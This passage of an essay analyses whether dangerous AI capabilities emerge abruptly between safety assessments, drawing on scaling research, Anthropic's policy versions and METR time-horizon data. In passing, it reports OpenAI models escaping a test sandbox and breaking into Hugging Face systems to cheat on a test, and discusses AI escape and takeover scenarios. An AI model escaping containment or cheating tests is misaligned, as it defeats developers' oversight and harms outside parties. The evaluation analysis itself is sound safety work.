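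Their explanation is plausible. When the chances of success multiply along a chain, the final result curves upward, so a straight line fitted to models that score near zero will underestimate the better ones. But this is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on forecasts, because the predictions were right about every step except the one that decides whether the answer is correct, which is the one a pass-fail test scores. A developer would have to multiply the step-by-step predictions together rather than extend the trend in final scores. The evidence is also thin. There were 50 questions of each type, so a single answer moves a model's score by two percentage points. Son and colleagues also suggest that splitting the tasks more finely would reveal purely linear trends, but this is a hypothesis.

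### Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It turns this kind of optimism into an explicit planning assumption, "approximate continuity", which means that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort. The paper does not assume smooth progress over calendar time, because AI systems that do research could make all of those inputs grow much faster.

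If this assumption holds, a developer can prepare for the capabilities that the next few increases in scale might plausibly bring and leave more distant ones for later. It can also use forecasts to decide when safeguards must be ready. Shah and colleagues note that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins. By the same reasoning, a developer with good forecasts could space its assessments further apart, although Shah and colleagues use the assumption to justify extrapolating trends rather than to set an interval.

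Proponents of this view accept sudden improvements if they are rare, confined to a narrow capability, and too small to take a model from completely incapable to reliable in a single jump. Their evidence includes a historical search by Grace and colleagues, who found several cases where a technology made more than a century's worth of progress at once but concluded that such cases were uncommon. They also argue that performance on narrow tasks almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling.

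How much that last claim helps depends on the size of a round. In the 32-step example, a 4x increase raises the success rate from 1% to 58%, which would be acceptable, but a 16x increase raises it from 1% to 94%, which would not be. The underlying improvement is equally smooth in both cases. So a developer can't justify a wide interval by assuming there will be no large jumps, because widening the interval can produce one.

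Smooth progress in general capabilities also doesn't guarantee smooth progress toward red lines. Shah and colleagues' evidence for smoothness comes mostly from broad benchmarks, and they accept that progress on narrow tasks is sometimes not smooth. Taking over the Zero Energy network, which GPT-6 Astra did and its predecessor could not, is a narrow task.

### When the curve bends, or nobody knows the steps

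A forecast that puts the crossing too late is much worse than one that puts it too early, which leads to some unnecessary testing. Hu and colleagues found tasks where the forecast would be too late. In their power law, log(−log s) falls along a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. But they proved that if each step of a task follows such a line, progress on the whole task slows down relative to a straight line, because the hardest steps come to dominate. A simple extrapolation would then put the crossing too early.

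But they also tested eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, progress sped up as the models grew, so a line fitted to the smaller models' results would have predicted the crossing too late. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries. Hu and colleagues suggested that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same problem, and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. Curves based on this idea fitted the results better, but they called their test of it superficial, and they fitted the curves after seeing the results instead of predicting them in advance.

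Smoother scoring may not always remove a jump. Wei and colleagues objected early on that strict scoring of final answers does not explain why the quality of intermediate steps also improves suddenly. In the Korean results, though, the intermediate steps improved predictably. But *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, which would be hard to explain by a pass mark.

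Even a smooth score is useful only if it determines the success rate. Hu and colleagues object that the rescored arithmetic doesn't do this, because knowing that a model gets more digits right isn't enough to predict when it will get whole answers right. Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traced the unpredictability of multiple-choice results to the probability that models put on the wrong options, so a forecaster who follows only the right option misses part of what decides the result.

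Partial credit also requires someone to know the right steps in advance. That is easy for arithmetic, where the correct digits are known, and for the Korean questions, where a program writes out the solution. The designers of a simulated network can list the steps of the attack they have in mind, but a model might take over the network by another route and still score badly on their list. If every attempt ends at step 6, the results provide no data on step 20 unless the testers start some attempts there.

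Repeated sampling counts only finished tasks, so it does not need a list of steps. But it needs at least a few successes to extrapolate from, and in the 32-step example the model at 1x would succeed about once in a trillion tries.

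## Second view: the danger itself is all-or-nothing, so the jump is real

If a network attack stalls at step 31 of 32, the attacker doesn't control the network. People who hold this view accept the finding of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that giving partial credit on a test often removes the jump in scores. But they argue that on dangerous tasks the pass-fail score is the one that tracks the harm, so changing the scoring doesn't remove the jump in danger.

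Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sudden gains in AI ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Measuring height gives a smoother graph, but an athlete who can jump 95 centimetres still hits the hurdle. The essay argues that many real tasks work this way because they require a series of successes.

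Building a biological weapon takes a series of steps that must all succeed. OpenAI's tests, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), cover five stages, from the initial idea to release. Someone with an 80% chance of getting through each stage would have a 33% chance of completing all five. Raising the chance at each stage to 95% would raise the overall chance to 77%. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the word "gate" for the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor.

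### From gradual skill to sudden danger

Simon Lermen (2026) makes this argument in *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He defends a scenario from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI system combines several dangerous abilities to take over the world. Critics had objected that because AI has improved gradually, these abilities are unlikely to arrive with little warning.

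Lermen argues that a system whose intelligence rises by the same amount every day will still go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them in a fairly short period. He applies this to specific abilities, including escaping a developer's control, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. None of them seems to require wildly superhuman skill, and all of them improve with general intelligence, so he expects them to arrive close together. Since the danger comes from the combination, a model could suddenly become dangerous when it gains the last missing ability. If one ability takes much longer than the others, the others will be even stronger by the time it arrives.

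The weakest step is the claim that the abilities will arrive together. Lermen concedes that they might not, and progress so far has been uneven. According to CSIS, cyber threats are emerging faster than biological ones, because a network attack takes place entirely on computers, while making a pathogen requires materials and laboratory work.

His chess example comes from Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic. Chess programs have gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. (The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results.) Jones writes that in 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and that ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

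These numbers aren't quite consistent. Elo ratings use the same logistic curve as the one-step task, with rating points in place of the logarithm of effective compute. A drop from a 90% score to 10% takes 763 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years, a grandmaster who started at 90% would still score 34%.

Historically, computers also overtook top grandmasters more slowly. ChessBase reported that the grandmasters had once led the best computers by about 300 rating points, and that a decade later the two sides were level and had been for about five years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the overtaking to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902, above the highest human rating until then, Garry Kasparov's 2851.

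Chess therefore supports Lermen's point about the shape of the curve, but it is poor evidence that a crossing will happen unnoticed between assessments. Fifteen years is short compared with four decades of progress, but yearly tests of the best program would have tracked the whole change. His programming example is closer to the problem a developer faces. He thinks AI coding tools went from somewhat useful to revolutionary in the nine months between Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer testing every three months would have run about three assessments in that period. However, this is his impression of the tools' usefulness, and he gives no measured success rate.

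### Whether a warning sign comes first

A developer that expects a sudden crossing can test for an easier ability that should appear earlier. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, question whether this works in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They say many arguments that a model is safe assume testers will see these precursors before the dangerous ability arrives.

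Testing for a precursor is meant to give the developer time to put safeguards in place before the dangerous ability appears. But the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, in which case the danger arrives before the next assessment. The two could also appear together, for instance because a third factor produced both, and then even frequent assessments would give no advance warning. A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), adds that a model might reach the dangerous ability without the precursor at all. It calls for regulators to make developers state and justify their assumptions about precursors, and to halt development when the justification is inadequate.

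*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) is more hopeful. It proposes a standard list of "but for" skills, without which a harmful action is impossible, and suggests using them as penultimate red lines. If a skill really is necessary, the danger can't arrive before it. But this establishes only the order, since the skill could appear years before the danger or both could appear in the same model.

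In the 32-step example, the whole task needs 11 times as much effective compute as a single step to reach a 50% success rate. A developer that raised the alarm when a model could do a typical step half the time would have nearly two 4x intervals to prepare. But that alarm would come very early, when the model would finish the whole task less than once in a billion tries. And if one step is much harder than the rest, testing that step gives no advance warning, because the model becomes able to do it and the whole task at the same time.

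*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measured the gap between a warning sign and the new ability it predicted. The warning sign combined a signal from inside the model with a graded score of its behaviour, since either alone produced false alarms in some conditions. In the experiments, the ability appeared at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the training time at which the warning came. If compute grows in proportion to training time, assessments at every fourfold increase in compute would land in a gap of that size only 8% to 22% of the time. A developer testing at such wide intervals would therefore usually miss the warning, even if it was real and informative. The method involves measuring both signals frequently throughout training, and the paper does not claim that it works on the most capable models.

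Barnett and Thiergart show that developers have not justified relying on precursors. They do not show that precursors fail, and they did not measure any gaps. But a developer that wants to use a precursor as its alarm needs some estimate of the gap, and that estimate has to cover the hardest step.

### Danger at a 1% success rate

The argument assumes that harm is pass-fail, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Part of an attack can do damage by itself. According to CSIS, in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. The break-in would have been serious even if they had found nothing useful. A developer may therefore need separate red lines for break-ins and for complete takeovers, but each of those outcomes can still be pass-fail.

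Repeated attempts are a bigger problem for the argument. The formula for a model's chance of passing a ten-try test also gives an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance, since 1 − 0.99^100 is about 0.63. At Anthropic's figure of about $1,000 per attempt, 100 tries would cost about $100,000, which a criminal group might well spend. A model that nearly always fails can therefore be dangerous, and the danger doesn't jump when its success rate passes 50%.

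The calculation depends on what a 1% success rate means. If the model can always break into one network in 100 and never into the others, an attacker who wants a particular victim gains nothing by trying again. But an attacker who will accept any victim can try 100 different networks and still have a 63% chance of breaking into at least one. The strong correlation between repeated attempts in METR's data is therefore more reassuring for a single well-defended target than for everyone else.

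CSIS compares an actor's resources to a partly built ladder, with AI adding some of the missing rungs. People can also supply the steps that a model can't do. The model in the 32-step example gets each step right 87% of the time and finishes 1% of the time. If an expert can repair one failed step per attempt, the model finishes about 6% of the time, and with three repairs it finishes 37% of the time. If all the difficulty is in one step, a single expert who can do that step can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that almost always does.

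Help on this scale also makes danger more gradual across society. A state with a large team of experts could use a model to cause harm long before a novice could, so actors cross the threshold at different times. This is a serious objection if the worry is the total amount of cybercrime. It matters less for a red line meant to prevent a single catastrophe, because one capable actor is enough to cause it.

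Both objections show that danger can begin well below a 50% success rate, but they don't make the crossing more gradual for a given attacker, and retries make it steeper. If one step has a crossing width of 16x, the chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once rises from 10% to 90% over about 7x. On the 32-step task, 100 tries narrow the crossing width from 7.2x to 1.5x.

The dangerous range also moves to success rates that a short test is unlikely to detect. At a success rate of just 0.7% per try, an attacker with 100 tries has an even chance of succeeding at least once, but a ten-try test would record no successes 93% of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says more generally that the worst behaviour testers find is typically a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

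Attackers may also get more out of each try than the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws in one class. With better tools from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

### Where the red line belongs

How far below 50% the danger begins depends mostly on what a failure costs the attacker. Suppose an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds or a failure ends the campaign, for instance because the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. If each failure ends the campaign with probability d, the chance of eventual success is

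P = s / (s + (1 − s)d).

The attacker's odds of success over the whole campaign are the odds on one try divided by d. If one failure in ten ends the campaign, the attacker's odds are ten times those on one try.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Eventual success if each try succeeds 1% of the time | Success rate per try that gives an even chance | Chance that a ten-try test sees a success at that rate |
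|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1% | about 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 61% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% | 98% |
| 100% | 1% | 50% | over 99% |

When an attacker loses little by failing and can tell whether an attempt has worked, as when looking for any poorly defended company to break into, the red line should be set at a success rate of around 1% or lower. A ten-try test is nearly useless for detecting a rate that low, so evaluators need other evidence, such as results from many more attempts or success on the separate steps. Shah and colleagues describe mapping each capability threshold to a measurable score on a set of tests. For this kind of task, that score should be far lower than one at which the model looks competent.

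The red line can be set at a higher success rate if one failure ends the attempt, as it might if the operators of a closely watched system noticed the attack and locked the system down. Ten test runs will usually reveal a model that succeeds close to half the time. The red line should still be below 50% if success would be catastrophic, because even a 10% chance of disaster is unacceptable and several groups may each get one try. If ten groups each have a 5% chance, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, provided that one group's failure doesn't warn the defenders against the others.

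The same task can belong in different rows of the table for different people. CSIS describes research in which AI models generated thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. The researchers made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. A success rate of about 5% was enough for an expert laboratory, which could test hundreds of candidates and recognise the ones that worked. A novice with the same model might run out of money or materials after one attempt, and might not be able to tell whether it worked. A developer therefore has to decide whose attempts it is worried about before it can say what success rate is too high. It then has to test the model with the kind of help that person would have.

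## Third view: assessments should not be spaced by compute

A model can get better at a dangerous task after training ends. Its developer may fine-tune it further, someone may connect it to better tools, or a user may pay for it to work longer on each attempt. People who hold the third view argue that a schedule based on compute misses these gains, however close together the assessments are, because the gains don't add to the compute used to set the schedule.

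The success rate is a function s(C, B, T), where C is effective compute, B is the inference budget, and T is the model's fine-tuning and tools. The inference budget is the number of tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) or the amount of computation a model may use on one attempt. A compute rule requires a new assessment once C has grown by some factor r since the last one. If only B or T changes, C stays the same, so the rule doesn't require a new assessment, whether r is 4, 2 or 1.1.

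Effective compute could in theory cover some of these gains, since it measures the level a model reaches. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines it by a pretrained model's performance before fine-tuning. Anthropic tracked later improvements by the number of months elapsed instead, because it had no metric for their effect.

That effect can be large. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. On the one-step curve with a crossing width of 16x, this rise is equivalent to an 11-fold increase in effective compute, almost twice the 6x safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy. The slope is an assumption, but a gentler one would make the equivalent increase bigger. An assessment with the weaker tools would have been badly wrong however recently the developer had run it.

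### What a larger inference budget buys

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models improve when they can use more tokens per attempt. The researchers, most of them at AISI, tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the typical defaults. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary and continued.

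Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. Each attempt was scored by its best answer, so one right answer was enough on most of the benchmarks.

The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the usual published level, or the top of the usual range, to the study's limit. The last column shows this gain per tenfold increase in budget.

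| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
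| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The low figure for TerminalBench is misleading, because its budget grew by a factor of only 1.4. If the same pace held over a tenfold increase, the gain would be close to that on FrontierMath, though 1.4 is a small range to extrapolate from. HealthBench really is flat, since a 625-fold increase in budget added almost nothing. The two large gains are also uncertain, because McFadyen and colleagues report margins of error nearly as wide as the gains. They used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the 11.7-point gain amounts to between one and two problems.

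The results closest to a red line come from cyber tests that AISI had already run on an overlapping set of models. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. This is a low bar, because a model counted as still improving if the last doubling of its budget added as little as 0.3 percentage points. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have levelled off because the range was too hard for it, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps on average.

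Results also depend on how testers use the compute. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the tokens added 0.3 points, but letting models revise their answers added 14.4 points over their first submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, revising answers added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they weren't. An attacker trying to break into a network usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, so the gain with feedback is probably the better guide to cyberattacks. Someone who can't check the result gains less from revising. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

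Newer models gained more from large budgets. They solved more tasks on every benchmark in that comparison, and the extra tasks were mostly hard ones on the capture-the-flag tasks and FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later models generally kept improving. A developer that tests every model with the same modest budget will therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last, even if it tests on schedule.

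This still doesn't show that a larger budget alone can make a compute schedule fail. Near the middle of the curve, a 12-point gain from 44% to 56% is equivalent to a 1.4x increase in effective compute on a one-step task with a width of 16x, or a 1.8x increase if the width is 256x. Both are well within a 4x interval. The danger is in the lower tail of the 32-step task, where a 1.6x increase is enough to raise the success rate from 1% to 10%. If a larger budget improves each step the way compute does, it could turn a likely fail on Anthropic's old ten-try test into a likely pass.

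A developer can prepare for larger budgets by testing with a bigger budget than any likely attacker would use today. If it also reports the success rate at every budget rather than at one, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, the result remains useful as attackers' budgets grow, up to the largest budget tested. It is harder to allow for tools that nobody has built yet, so the argument against spacing assessments by compute is much stronger for tools than for budgets.

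Falling prices also increase the budget an attacker can afford, even if the developer changes nothing. Companies have given this little attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies by the non-profit SaferAI, scored how well they monitor changes in risk from outside the model, such as better-equipped attackers or the falling cost of drawing out a model's abilities. Ten companies scored 10% or less.

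### How Anthropic's interval changed

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy still required an assessment at every 4x increase in effective compute, but extended the three-month interval to six months. Under the screening test in version 2.2, from May 2025, a model needs a full assessment if it is "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic defines as 4x or more in effective compute. It also needs one when six months' worth of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". (Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do.) A model that meets neither condition needs no further testing unless a designated executive orders a full assessment.

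Anthropic also planned to measure effective compute differently, by tracking performance during pretraining on a weighted mix of data related to its red lines, such as coding and science. This partly answers the objection that average loss covers too much unrelated text, but Anthropic called the method an open research question.

Anthropic lengthened the cadence to improve the quality of its tests. In a review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished its latest round of assessments three days late and that its teams had used the delay to improve their elicitation. Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the three-month cadence "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over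 more comprehensive testing".

Frequent assessment takes a lot of staff time as well as computing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic hoped to finish testing a model and reach a decision within about a month. If each assessment takes a month, a company that tests every three months spends a third of the year on assessments, and one that tests every six months spends a sixth. The same few specialists run the tests and improve them, so testing more often leaves them less time to improve the tests.

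Longer gaps between assessments leave more progress untested. To illustrate a definition in version 3.4, Anthropic uses a pace of 9x a year in effective compute, with 3x from more computing and 3x from better methods. At this pace, effective compute grows 1.7x in three months and 3x in six. Extending the interval from three months to six therefore makes effective compute about 1.7 times higher by the next assessment, which is a small difference compared with the 11-fold error from testing GPT-4 Turbo with poor tools. On these figures, the extension was sensible, provided that Anthropic's teams used the extra time to improve the tests. Reaching 4x would take between seven and eight months, so an assessment would usually be due under the six-month schedule before it was due under the compute rule.

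### From an alarm level to a judgement

Version 2.0 also dropped the 6x buffer. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Dropping the buffer affects the chance of crossing a threshold between tests more than the change from three months to six does, because the buffer made a 4x interval safe.

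In its place, Anthropic required a positive case that a model was far enough below each red line. Testers had to forecast informally how much the model would improve by the next full assessment. If Anthropic could not make the case, it would act as though the model had crossed the line. If a model was only just below the line, the executive in charge could limit further training to less than the usual 4x. Anthropic also kept one early warning sign, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that reached this point would be tested for the full ability to automate AI research.

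Under this approach, the trigger is that the company can no longer show that a model is safe, even if the model has not reached a particular score on any test. This gives better protection against a sudden crossing, because repeated scores of zero on an all-or-nothing task do not prove that the next model will fail too. But it depends on the judgement of people who want to release the model. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

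Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the compute interval. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it wrote, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report covers the company's publicly deployed models and internal models that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic also promised to publish an analysis between reports when it released a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant additional risks.

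Anthropic kept the same 3–6 months in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, and required the information in each report to be no more than 30 days old at publication. It also narrowed the 30-day rule to internal models that pose much greater risks of serious misalignment (an AI system working against its developer's intentions) or automated research than any it had already publicly analysed. A model that is dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon would not trigger that rule before release.

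These clauses set deadlines for publishing an analysis of models already in use inside or outside the company, whereas the first policy required tests at set points, including during training. Anthropic may still test more often than it publishes. But the timing rules no longer require a check partway through a training run, so an outsider can't use them to work out how much a model might improve between tests.

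### Waiting for a jump

Other companies had also set intervals by compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for assessments at every 2x increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for one at every 6x. By December 2025, SaferAI's reviewers found that Anthropic was the only one of twelve companies to specify both a fixed period and a growth in compute. They gave it full marks for assessment frequency, but Anthropic dropped the compute half of the rule two months later. The South Korean company Naver came second, with a rule of every three months or whenever performance grew sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less. The scores reflect companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do.

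The reviewers also criticised Google DeepMind's newer wording, arguing that how often a company tests should not depend on first noticing a jump in capability. This is a good objection, because testing is meant to find out whether there has been a jump. It applies equally to Anthropic's promise to publish an extra analysis for a model it judges "significantly more capable".

Cheap automated tests can detect a jump and show a company when to run the full, expensive ones, but only if they measure the skill that matters. Over the 4x compute interval in which success on the 32-step task rises from 1% to 58%, the score on a benchmark of single steps would rise only 11 points, which a busy team might see as ordinary progress. If the test date were fixed, the team would at least have to run the full test.

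The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, combines light checks with a fixed deadline for a full risk assessment. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must run "lighter-touch model evaluations at appropriate trigger points", complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market, and monitor the model afterwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must define their risk tiers in advance so that they can't adjust their tolerance when a release decision is due.

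Trigger points suit the third view better than a compute interval does. A developer can run a check whenever it adds a tool, finishes a round of fine-tuning or raises the budget it offers to users, without first having to notice a jump in capability. It would still miss improvements made by others, such as a better set of tools that an attacker builds around the model. To catch those, it also needs to test on scheduled dates, which the word "appropriate" doesn't specify.

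### What a compute schedule still offers

The big advantage of compute over the alternatives is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. It argues that training compute is quantifiable, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it, but accepts that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Only part of this argument for raw compute applies to effective compute, which depends on a company's own estimate of how much its methods have improved.

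Suppose a company plans a model with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor. Under a 4x rule, it can schedule one assessment partway through the run and another at the end, reserve the staff and compute, and prepare stronger safeguards in case the first assessment shows they are needed. A calendar rule could miss the middle of the run if training took less than three months. Triggers based on new tools or fine-tuning would usually come only after the run, when the company had already spent the money and the model's weights could be stolen.

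Developers can also use compute to decide when to pause a training run. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than it could yet provide, it would pause any later training run that reached the same effective compute as that model. It could do this without knowing how capable the finished model would be.

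## How steep the crossing is in practice

The crossing widths in the examples so far have been assumptions. The best-known data on real success rates come from METR and show success falling gradually as tasks get longer, but that curve pools many different tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task have already suggested that models go from mostly failing a single task to mostly passing it faster than the pooled curve implies, and METR's data allow a rough estimate of how much faster.

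### METR's curve

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions, it then fits a curve to each model's results:

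s = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here s is the success rate, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. This is the same logistic curve as for the one-step task, with task length in place of effective compute. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

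The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, is h · (1/4)^(1/β). Its ratio to the 50% horizon therefore depends only on the slope, β. A slope of 1 gives a ratio of 0.25, and a shallower slope gives a lower ratio.

Ord calculated that if a model fails at a constant rate per minute of human time, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32). Three equal stretches of work in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a 51% chance of all succeeding. If the failure rate instead falls as the task goes on, with the κ of about 0.6 that Hamilton (2026) fitted, the ratio would be 0.15.

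| Model and estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite, 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite, March 2026 | about 55 min | about 20 min | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite, 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger suite, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Ord considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 close enough to his prediction, given the noise. That ratio was also typical of its time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio was much further from the prediction.

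A mistake by METR accounts for part of that. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month as about 55 and 20 minutes, so the ratio had risen slightly above Ord's prediction. But Claude Opus 4.6 still had a ratio of only 0.10 after the correction. METR added a few more models that spring, ending in May with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. However, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

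### Why the curve is so shallow

A few failures on very short tasks can flatten the whole fitted curve, because the logistic formula predicts near-certain success on those tasks. METR tested this by pretending that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to at least 0.22.

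Errors in the human times also make the crossing look less steep. If METR lists a hard eight-hour task as taking two hours, a model that fails it appears to fail a short task. When nobody has completed a task and its length is a guess, METR estimates that the guess is within a factor of four of the true value 80% of the time. Most long tasks have only guessed times. When it announced the larger suite, METR (2026) said it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A rough correction for these errors changes Claude Opus 4.6's horizons to 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17.

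Even if task times were measured perfectly, tasks of the same length would differ in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its success rate averaged about 50% on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, but it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

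In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) tried to measure this spread by modelling each task's difficulty as depending partly on its length and partly on chance. For a model that a commenter took to be Claude Opus 4.5, he calculated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR objected that Moss had treated guessed task lengths as exact, which exaggerates the spread. The statistician's own model, which handled the guesses separately, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Both agree that tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, but they disagree about how much.

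### From the pooled curve to a single task

The pooled curve predicts implausibly slow progress when applied to a single task. With Claude Opus 4.6's slope, β, the 50% horizon would have to grow by a factor of 81^(1/β), or about 1,600, for the success rate to rise from 10% to 90%. Moss estimates that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. At that pace, the crossing would take nearly four years, and yearly tests would give a developer enough warning.

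Success rates on real tasks can rise much faster. METR published results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the six public tasks where Opus 4.5 had not always succeeded. It measured Opus 4.6 about two months after Opus 4.5.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model training | 0% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| Code-contest inference | 25% | 100% |
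| Small-scale scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Embedding repair | 50% | 100% |
| Local research question | 0% | 0% |

In Ruiqi Zhao's refit of METR's data, the 50% horizon grew 2.3-fold between these two models. On a pooled curve with either model's slope, that growth would raise a 25% success rate to less than 40%, but the success rates on the two tasks that started at 25% rose to 100% and 86%.

These six tasks probably overstate the usual speed. Four come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that mostly involve optimising something, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at those. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.) Choosing tasks on which the older model did badly also favours large gains, partly through luck, since each success rate comes from only a few attempts. But on one task, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% in a single release, which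 no one could have predicted from the smooth trend in METR's averages.

Repeated attempts allow a better estimate of the typical speed. In Zhao's model, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

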